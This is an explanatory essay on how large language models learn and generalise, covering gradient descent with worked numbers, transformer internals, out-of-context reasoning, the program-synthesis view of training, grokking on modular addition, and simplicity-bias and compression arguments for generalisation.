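# How large language models generalise, and what interpretability can explain

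## What is built by hand and what is learned

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every token that could come next. A token is a whole word, a fragment of a word or a single character, and each one has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. To produce a sentence, software draws one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do this many times per reply.

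Engineers write the procedure that adjusts a large language model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, but they don't write the rules that make it score one word above another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that conventional software follows hand-written instructions, whereas deep learning models learn a task from data.

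### The part that people write

The division is easiest to see in a very small model. In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses about 200 lines of Python to carry out the whole process of training a network to invent names. The file fetches a list of real names (the data). It also contains a formula that turns letters and weights into scores for the next letter (the architecture), a measure of how badly those scores matched the actual next letter (the loss function), and a rule for changing the weights so that the loss falls (the optimiser).

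Karpathy's network has a vocabulary of 27 tokens, the 26 letters plus a marker for the edge of a name, and the sizes he picked give it 4,192 weights. The code sets them to random numbers around zero. After that, a single line of code changes them, updating each weight once in each of 1,000 training steps. The file contains no rules about vowels or about which letters tend to end a name. Any such patterns that the trained network follows are stored in its weights. Karpathy fixed the random seed, so anyone who runs the file should get the same weights, but they can't find those values by reading the code.

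Much larger models have the same division, but people make more of the choices. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They took their tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into tokens, from an earlier model. They had the network take in 8,192 tokens at a time for most of its training. They assembled about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, plus a further 100 billion chosen to strengthen areas such as mathematics and programming. For the later stages of training, they tried several step sizes side by side because theory offers little guidance there. The choices people make also change over time. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the leading open models that use a common design called mixture-of-experts have been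 trained since 2025 with an optimiser called Muon instead of the older AdamW, at least where developers disclosed the recipe.

Engineers probably influence what a model can do most directly by choosing its training data, and even that influence is indirect. Including more mathematics makes training more likely to produce some procedure for arithmetic, but does not specify which procedure.

### One update, with numbers

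The basic method for finding weights is gradient descent. Google's *Linear regression* course page describes it as a loop: calculate the loss, find which direction to move the weights to reduce it, move them slightly in that direction, and repeat until the loss stops falling.

In a simple case, a model has a single weight, w, which multiplies its input. The only training example has input 2 and correct output 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², and w starts at 1. The model's output is then 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w rises. Here it is 2 × (2w − 6) × 2, or −16 when w is 1, and the minus sign means that a larger w would lower the loss. The optimiser multiplies the gradient by a small step size, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.

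| Updates so far | Weight | Output for input 2 | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 16.000 | −16.00 |
| 1 | 1.800 | 3.600 | 5.760 | −9.60 |
| 2 | 2.280 | 4.560 | 2.074 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.746 | −3.46 |

Every update removes 40% of the remaining distance between w and 3, and after twenty updates w is 2.9999. A person typed in the example, the loss formula, the starting value and the 0.05, but not the 3.

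Anyone could solve this one directly. If we add a second example, with input 1 and correct output 4, no value of w fits both. The same loop, run on the sum of the two losses, settles at 3.2, a number that appears in neither the data nor the code.

Training a language model uses the same loop with a different loss. In Karpathy's file, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct next token. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 27 tokens has a loss of about 3.30, and one that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. The software works backwards through the calculation to get a gradient for every weight, and the optimiser then adjusts each weight slightly.

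According to Google's page, the loss of a linear model, like the one in the small example, forms a bowl with a single lowest point, so gradient descent reaches the best weights wherever it starts. The loss of a deep network isn't guaranteed to have this shape, so where training ends can depend on the random starting weights, the order of the data and the optimiser.

### What happens to an input

Most current language models are transformers, and the architecture fixes the sequence of operations. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The list has 16 entries in Karpathy's model and thousands in large models. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes as a shared memory at each token position that every layer reads from and writes to.

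A layer has two parts, and each adds its output to the stream. Writing h for the stream's current value, and leaving out some rescaling, the calculation is:

h′ = h + attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. Learned matrices calculate a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The better one position's query matches another position's key, the larger the share of the other position's value it receives. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the values and one further matrix determine what arrives. In the sentence "Anna gave Ben her coat", attention could carry information about Anna to the position of "her". In a model that writes text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so attention can only carry information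 forwards.

The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It expands the vector, from 16 numbers to 64 in Karpathy's case, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, such as setting negatives to zero, and compresses the result to the original size. Barez and colleagues note that MLPs often transform features of the input and retrieve facts, but this is a finding about trained models, not part of the design.

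After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The model computes new activations for every input, using weights that stay fixed after training.

Because each layer only adds to the stream, a researcher can split the stream's final value exactly into contributions from individual components. This is an advantage over many other designs, but each contribution is still a list of unlabelled numbers. Engineers know every multiplication the model performs, but they cannot tell from the design which one amounts to recognising a name, or whether any single one does.

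### Training in stages, and reasoning in text

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token across an enormous and varied body of text. This produces a "base model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for the leading models. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained their 32-billion-weight model in about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips.

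Finetuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as sample conversations or medical images. It changes the same weights with the same kind of update as the original training. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to outputs that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

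A user can put a few worked examples in a prompt, and the model will often continue the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, unlike pretraining and finetuning, in-context learning does not change the model's weights. The examples affect only the activations, and their effect ends once they are no longer in the context window, the text that the model can process at once.

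A model can also use its context window as scratch paper. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Every token it writes becomes part of the input to the following forward passes, so the result of one step is available to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube", while one that first wrote out and compared several candidates arrived at the coffee bean.

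### Three kinds of generalisation

Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. The word covers different achievements, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of another.

The most familiar kind of generalisation is handling new examples of the same sort. After training on many 19th-century Romantic poems, a model can recognise another one. Engineers routinely measure this by keeping part of the data out of training and testing the model on it.

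A model can also carry behaviour learned from one kind of example over to other kinds. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to act in general as though it belonged to that century. The training examples were only about birds, so they were equally compatible with a model that used old bird names and was otherwise unchanged.

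There are also conclusions that follow from stated facts but that no text has stated. If one document gives a singer's year of birth and another lists prizewinners by year, a reader can combine them to work out who won a prize in the year the singer was born. Karpathy's model could not show this kind of generalisation because it was trained on a list of names, which contains no facts to combine.

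In practice, it is hard to be sure that a test question is new to a model trained on trillions of tokens of text, let alone that it is a new kind of question. Developers sometimes find that test questions were in the training data. Outsiders can search the training text that Ettinger and colleagues released, but few developers of leading models let outsiders search theirs.

The training data alone also doesn't determine how a model will generalise. If we give the toy model from earlier a second adjustable number, b, its output becomes w × input + b. We train it again on the single example of input 2 and output 6, so any pair of numbers with 2w + b = 6 has a loss of zero. If both start at 0, gradient descent ends at w = 2.4 and b = 1.2, and the output for an input of 5 is 13.2. If w starts at 0 but b starts at 5, training ends at w = 0.4 and b = 5.2, and the output for the same input is 7.2.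 The inductive bias of training is whatever makes it end in one zero-loss solution rather than another, and in this case the starting point makes the difference.

### Reasoning that never appears in the text

It is unremarkable for a model to reach an unstated conclusion by writing out the steps, because a reader can follow them. It is harder to explain how a model does this when it answers immediately. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term out-of-context reasoning for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning, and that reasoning is not in the context window.

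Evans's main example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model can write that Swift was born in 1989, that Camilo José Cela won the 1989 prize, and that the answer is therefore Cela. This is in-context reasoning, because the model writes the year before it writes the name. But a model may also reply "Camilo José Cela" without writing any tokens first, and Evans presumes that the forward pass then combines the two facts. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was much weaker at such questions than recent models are.

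Evans also counts cases where some of this reasoning could be said to happen during training rather than while the model is answering. One model, after finetuning on risky financial choices that never mentioned the word "risk", described itself as risk-loving. None of the examples contained that general description, so the weight updates must have captured something the examples had in common.

An earlier definition, from Berglund and colleagues in 2023, required only that a model recall specific facts from training that are absent from the context. Giving Swift's year of birth would meet that definition but not Evans's, because it takes no reasoning.

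The weak point of the Nobel example is that the model may have simply retrieved the combined fact from memory, since some web page may have stated it. Evans grants that researchers often do not know for sure, and looks for questions whose answers are very unlikely to have been memorised. He thinks this one probably qualifies. That becomes less likely each year as the example circulates online, where later models may train on it, so careful experiments tend to use invented facts or unusual combinations.

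Even if memory is ruled out, a correct answer leaves two questions open. The first is why training ends in the solution it does, since countless settings of the weights would predict the training text about equally well, and only some of them would also give the right answer about Cela. One hypothesis is that training acts as a search among programs and favours simple ones. The second question is by what steps the trained model reaches an answer that nobody stated.

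## Training as a search for programs

Some researchers describe deep learning as program synthesis to explain why training ends in one solution rather than another. In the strongest version of the claim, gradient descent succeeds because it finds short, structured programs that account for the training data. These programs also work on new inputs because a regular process produced the data, and a short description of the data usually has to capture that process. The view is common at AI companies and in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, but few people have defended it at length.

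The idea that training searches for programs is older than today's language models. In 2017 Karpathy described neural networks as software written in weights. People specify the behaviour they want through examples, and an optimiser searches part of "program space" for a program that fits them. In *Spaces of programs and synthesis*, dmurfet (2018) collected this and similar remarks, and pointed out that mathematicians had a good theory of programs but no theory of finding them this way.

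### What counts as a program

Here a program means a computation built from simple pieces that each read only a few inputs. Suppose the task is to determine whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. A lookup table needs 1,048,576 entries, one for each setting of the switches. A chain of 19 logic gates, each comparing two bits and outputting whether they differ, computes the same answer. The limit on inputs is essential because a piece that read all 20 switches could itself be the lookup table.

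Any transformer is trivially a program, because a computer runs it. The hypothesis is about what training adds. The architecture is like a chip with a generic grid of logic blocks, and the weights are like the configuration that turns the grid into a particular circuit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that small feedforward networks can directly encode small binary circuits, so networks can at least represent circuits of this kind.

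### Solomonoff induction

The hypothesis borrows its ideal from Ray Solomonoff, who worked out in the 1960s how a learner with unlimited computing power could predict any sequence. The learner considers every program that reproduces the data so far, and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for the total weight of a string x:

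M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The learner calculates the probability of each possible next bit by dividing the total weight of the remaining programs that output it by the total weight of all the remaining programs.

Suppose a 20-bit rule and a 200-bit lookup table both fit the observations. The rule has a weight of 2^−20, about one in a million, and the table has a weight of 2^−200, so the rule counts for 2^180 times as much, or roughly 1.5 × 10^54. If the observations fix 150 of a table's bits and leave 50 free, 2^50 tables fit, but their combined weight is only 2^−150, so the prediction still follows the rule.

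If a 20-bit program generates the data, M(x) never falls below 2^−20, however long the data run, so the learner's total loss never exceeds 20 bits.

Nobody can run this learner, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever produce the required output. Even approximations that cut off slow programs take exponential time, and trying every 200-bit program would take 2^200 attempts. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical study of the theory, points out that any predictor people can build must use a particular, computable measure of description length. The hypothesis about deep learning is that gradient descent finds similar solutions with a feasible amount of computation.

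### How a small network adds

The clearest evidence comes from a network that performs one small arithmetic task. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that networks trained on such tasks could go from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen examples long after they had fitted the training examples. They called this delayed jump "grokking".

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) then worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. So 100 + 50 = 37, just as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. By about the 1,400th update, it had memorised its training pairs but still failed on the rest.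 At around 10,000 updates, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

The network places the numbers around a circle. For a whole-number frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 360 × k × a/113 degrees. With k = 1, the numbers run round the circle in order. With k = 14, one of the frequencies this network used, each number sits 14 places further round than the one before. Leaving out complete turns, 100 is then at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. These add up to 210.3°, the angle for 37. The network doesn't need to take away 113 separately, because moving on by 113 numbers always makes a whole number of turns.

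The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, holds the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself. For 100 these are −0.768 and 0.640, and for 50 they are 0.341 and 0.940. The attention and MLP layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The results, −0.864 and −0.504, are the cosine and sine of 210.3°. The network then scores every candidate answer c by how close its angle is to that of the sum:

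score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

By another identity, this equals cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C, where C is the candidate's angle. The output matrix therefore only needs to hold a cosine and a sine for each candidate. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate.

With a single frequency, though, it may be only slightly lower. At k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because it is eight steps from 37, and eight steps of 14 places come to 112, one place short of a full turn. The network gets round this by adding the scores from five frequencies:

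| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.6 |

The sums here weight the frequencies equally, which the trained network does only roughly. No wrong answer gets above 2.6 in these sums, because all five waves peak together only at the right answer.

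Nanda and colleagues had several reasons to believe that the network works this way. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed that the embedding made significant use of only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely followed a formula built from a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies varied between networks.

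### From memorising to calculating

The network changes gradually during training, even though its accuracy on unseen pairs seems to jump suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked this change by measuring the network's loss when they kept only the five frequencies, and its loss on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 updates, the network relied increasingly on the trigonometric method, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. It lost the remaining memorised answers over the next few thousand updates, and its accuracy jumped only then.

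Both methods fit the training pairs, so the fit alone can't explain the switch. The optimiser also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, and the trigonometric method could fit the pairs with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects small weights with short programs in general.

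The case fits the program hypothesis well. Storing the roughly 3,830 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, at just under 7 bits each, while a rule for addition modulo 113 takes far fewer. The network also found a rule that few programmers would have written. However, it had more than 200,000 weights both before and after the switch, so we can't tell from its size whether its program became shorter.

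*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same kind of solution in an image-generating network that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But if training searches for the shortest program, it doesn't always find the same one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies of the same task had found qualitatively different mechanisms after changes to the training settings, and that simpler networks without attention used many more frequencies than transformers did.

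### Is this more than a new name?

One objection is that the hypothesis is true but uninteresting, because any function fitting can be called program search. A program computes a function, so fitting a curve to data points is already a search among very simple programs.

Supporters reply that ordinary curve fitting searches a narrow family of functions that a person chose in advance, such as straight lines or polynomials. A large network can express almost any computation that runs efficiently, including a giant lookup table, yet training often finds one that generalises. This is surprising because the search space is so wide and nobody put a preference for short programs into the loss function.

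This reply depends on training actually being biased towards short programs. A network that memorises its data also implements a program, just a very long one, so the hypothesis rules out nothing unless it specifies that the programs are short.

Computer scientists also object to the name "program synthesis", which they have used for decades for methods that generate code from a specification or from examples. François Chollet, in a passage that dmurfet quotes, describes it as producing source code by a discrete search, in contrast to learning the parameters of a fixed network. "Program induction" is the closer term for learning programs from data. Some supporters prefer "synthesis" because gradient descent seems to build a solution gradually instead of testing candidates one by one, but such testing is also a standard technique in program synthesis. The critics are probably right about the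 name, which can also mislead because a conventional synthesiser returns code that a programmer can read, while training returns only weights.

### Bundles of heuristics

The most serious objection is that researchers who look inside networks trained on ordinary text often find large collections of partial rules instead of a compact algorithm.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, with 6 billion to 70 billion weights, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced some of a model's activations with those from a different prompt and measured how the answer changed, a method called activation patching. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons per layer in the later half of the network were enough to account for most of the correct answers.

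Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as whether a number is even. Each slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they usually make it the highest. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell more on prompts where that rule applied than on others.

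These rules built up gradually in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released versions from throughout training. Together they accounted for most of the correct answers from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well onwards. The model did not switch from one method to another, as the modular addition network did.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied largely the same models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) but reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, with a part that grows steadily with the number and circular parts that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, the models combine the two helices into one for the sum, much as the small network combines angles.

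Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching in a reconstruction of a number's activations made from just nine helix components. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points on average, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. The reconstruction did less well on other tasks, including division and multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

The two accounts may be more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding to the part of the helix that repeats every 2, and one that responds to results from 150 to 180 could be using the parts with longer periods. Nikankin and colleagues treat periodic features as one ingredient of the heuristics. Neither study found the column-by-column method taught in schools, and GPT-J correctly answered only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100. Both studies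 used models that represent a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that processes one digit at a time might learn a different method.

A bundle of heuristics is still a program in the sense defined earlier, and it is shorter than a full table of answers. For addition, Nikankin and colleagues examined 3,200 neurons, while about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers have a result of at most 1,000. The comparison is rough, since each neuron has thousands of weights, but it suggests that training on text found a solution between memorisation and an algorithm. This is a weaker result than the strongest form of the hypothesis predicts.

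### Same output, different insides

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient descent tends to produce networks organised like spaghetti code. They call the result a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes one concept separately in several places, and entangled because computations that should be independent interfere with each other.

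Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull. Users of the website Picbreeder bred it over many generations by choosing the images they liked. Each image came from a small network that turned a pixel's position into its colour. Kumar and colleagues took a network of the same shape, started it from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but in the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight might open or close the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

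The experiment shows that a network can produce a perfect output without a well-organised internal structure. But the network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it never had to generalise, and computing the two sides of the skull separately didn't make its output worse. The paper suggests training one network on many skulls to see whether it would learn symmetry, but leaves this for future work.

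Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is suggestive at best. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have come to use a single counting procedure or may just have had better coverage of the separate cases, and its answers alone can't show which explanation is right.

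Supporters of the program hypothesis can reply to any finding of disorder that researchers may be using the wrong tools. Neuroscientists who applied their usual methods to a simple microprocessor failed to work out how it functioned, although it was certainly running programs.

A good recent example of this is neural networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime, which had seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, with no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent disorder came from analysing them with a Fourier transform suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform suited to these exponents, the networks turned out to use only a few frequencies and to be doing addition again, this time on the exponents.

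The reply is reasonable, but it could be made about any network, however disordered, so it can't count as evidence until someone finds the hidden order. Kumar and colleagues also anticipated it. They examined the skull network from other directions, including by changing many weights at once in random combinations, and it still looked disordered.

### What is a program made of weights?

The hypothesis also lacks a central definition. Programs are discrete, and changing one symbol can change everything a program does. dmurfet quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that in computing there is no useful sense in which small changes go with small effects. Gradient descent, however, needs small changes in the weights to have small effects on the output.

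Behaviour alone can't define the program either. A network that had memorised all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would give the same answers as one that used trigonometry, but under the hypothesis they run different programs. Any boundaries dividing the space of possible weights into regions, one for each program, would be arbitrary. Between 1,400 and 9,400 updates, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied was partly memorising and partly calculating, and no single update turned one program into the other.

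Some researchers look for the answer in geometry. In many networks, some weights can change without affecting the output, such as those leading out of a neuron that is never active. The network then behaves like a smaller one, so the effective size of its program can vary while the number of weights stays fixed. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) applies the mathematics of these settings of the weights, called singularities, to Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. It allows the symbols in a machine's code to be uncertain, which gives a continuous space where ordinary programs are particular points. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) develops the connection between a program's structure and the geometry around its point. This work makes "a space of programs" precise for Turing machines, but nobody has yet extended it to a trained language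 model.

### How could small steps find one?

Even with a definition, we would still need to explain how the search works. Solomonoff's learner compares all programs at once, whereas gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the loss has no term for program length. One speculative answer is that programs with shared parts lie close together in weight space, with simpler ones on the way to more complex ones. Training could then build a program in stages instead of having to find all of it by chance.

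The modular addition network is consistent with this, since its method grew gradually over thousands of updates. But researchers had chosen to train it with strong weight decay, and its task had a very short solution. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* describes narrow networks as closely related to short programs but not identical to them, and leaves open whether neural networks' bias extends to short programs in general.

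*Solomonoff induction* expresses doubt that the theory could fully explain generalisation, even if it showed that networks favour one particular kind of simplicity. That finding would be a starting point, and researchers would still have to explain why that kind of simplicity suits the data networks learn from.

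## Why training finds solutions that generalise

A large network can fit its training examples in countless ways, and almost all of them give wrong answers on new inputs. Yet training tends to produce one of the few that work. Researchers have several explanations for this but have tested few of them directly on language models.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. One network, with about 1.65 million weights, classified every training picture correctly and 85.75% of unseen ones. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network with the same settings. It still reached 100% on the training pictures, although no pattern connected the pictures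 to their labels any more. On unseen pictures it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing.

According to classical theory, models generalise well because their capacity is too limited to fit noise. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. These networks fit random labels perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is as high as possible and the theory gives no useful guarantee about their performance on new data. The runs with real and random labels used the same architecture, number of weights and optimiser, so none of these can explain by itself why only one run generalised.

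Engineers also use techniques that discourage overfitting, such as weight decay and training on randomly cropped pictures. These helped only a little. With both, the network scored 89.05% on unseen pictures. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fit every label, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks were memorising the random labels while also learning the real pattern.

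### Why the data can't decide

Any learner that does better than guessing needs some bias that doesn't come from the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates this with a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. We know that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and want to know what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers.

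Suppose a function returns 4, 8 and 11 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11, and we want to predict its output for 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, so the answer is 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the examples equally well and gives 9. Past experience can't justify the first guess without a further assumption, because expecting new problems to resemble old ones is also a bias. Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems. They don't explain what bias neural networks have, where it comes from, or why it suits the data people train them on.

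### Simple functions take up more room

One possible reason training favours simple functions is the way weights map to functions. If each simple function corresponds to a much larger region of weight space than each complex one, training will probably end on a simple function even if it lands almost anywhere among the weights that fit the training data.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on networks that take seven bits as input and output one. There are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10^38 possible functions. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one computed. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how short a compression algorithm could make its list of 128 outputs. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^−K.

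The probability that random weights compute a particular function falls as 2^−K, where K is the function's complexity, but the number of functions with that complexity grows as 2^K. The two effects cancel, so random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. It is therefore an overstatement to say, as people sometimes do, that most weight settings compute simple functions. The bias towards simplicity is still very strong, since a function picked at random would almost always be complex. But if the probability fell slightly more slowly, complex functions would dominate. At 2^−0.9K, functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20.

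Researchers had found similar biases before but couldn't easily change them, so it was hard to tell whether the biases caused the good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using tanh as the nonlinear function and drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes. On the other 64, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse than those with the stronger bias when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

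This is good evidence that the bias matters, at least in small networks. Widening the starting weights could have had other effects, but Mingard and colleagues could also predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions using only the data and how often random weights produce each function. They saw the same pattern in small, fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, though they couldn't do the full calculation there. They did not test language models, and they suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the optimiser introduces.

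### Why short descriptions generalise

A preference for simple rules helps only if simple rules are more likely to be right. The usual argument that they are relies on counting. A rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion, of getting 200 random examples right. Only about two million rules can be described in 20 bits or fewer, so the chance that any bad rule among them gets all 200 right is below 1 in 600. But there are so many 200-bit rules that many bad ones could get all 200 right.

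*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) applies this argument to networks. It defines a small programming language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic, and shows how to turn any program in it into a network whose weights have a short description. If such a program generated the data, then the network with the shortest description that fits the data will probably be right on new examples.

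The main example is recognising prime numbers. Suppose we draw n random numbers between 1 and N and label each as prime or not. The shortest network that fits these labels then has an error rate of at most a constant times (ln N)/n, although nobody designed it to detect primes. For N = 1,000,000, a network that always answered "not prime" would already be right about 92% of the time. The bound guarantees a better result only when n is well above (ln N)², which is about 190. The theorem applies to the shortest network, however, and gives no reason to think that gradient descent finds it.

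Weight decay might partly explain why training finds solutions that generalise. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that, for long programs, the smallest total weight a network needs to compute a function is close to K/log₂K times the smallest nonzero weight, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that function. For a program of 1,000,000 bits, that multiple is about 50,000. Each nonzero weight can carry many bits because its position in a large grid also encodes information.

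An optimiser that perfectly minimised the loss plus a well-chosen penalty on the weights would therefore compress the data almost as well as the shortest program could. But real training may stop far from that minimum. The proof also applies only to networks that run the same layers repeatedly, with memory that grows as they run, whereas a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers. It does not show that random weights favour short programs, either. In very wide networks of this type, independently drawn weights either almost never have a small total or almost always give a network that never outputs anything.

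### Is there anything left to explain?

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that theory from before the deep learning boom already explains the random-label result. In his account, a model flexible enough to fit anything can still generalise if it has a soft preference for some solutions over others.

Wilson's example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that is larger for higher powers. If the data points lie on a line, the fit with the smallest penalty is that line. If they are pure noise, the polynomial can still pass through every one. So even a school-textbook model with this kind of penalty can both generalise and memorise. Soft preferences can even take the place of built-in rules. Engineers design convolutional networks to respond consistently when a picture shifts sideways, but Wilson reports that trained vision transformers,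 which lack this design, can be more consistent.

Wilson measures simplicity by the size of the compressed model. For error rates, one of the standard bounds he uses is:

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained model, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Any compressed file gives an upper limit on K. With 50,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the last term comes to:

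| Trained network | Bits | Added to training error |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses to one kilobyte | 8,000 | 0.24 |
| Has memorised 50,000 random labels | at least 166,000 | at least 1.07 |
| Stored as 1.65 million uncompressed 32-bit weights | 52.8 million | 19 |

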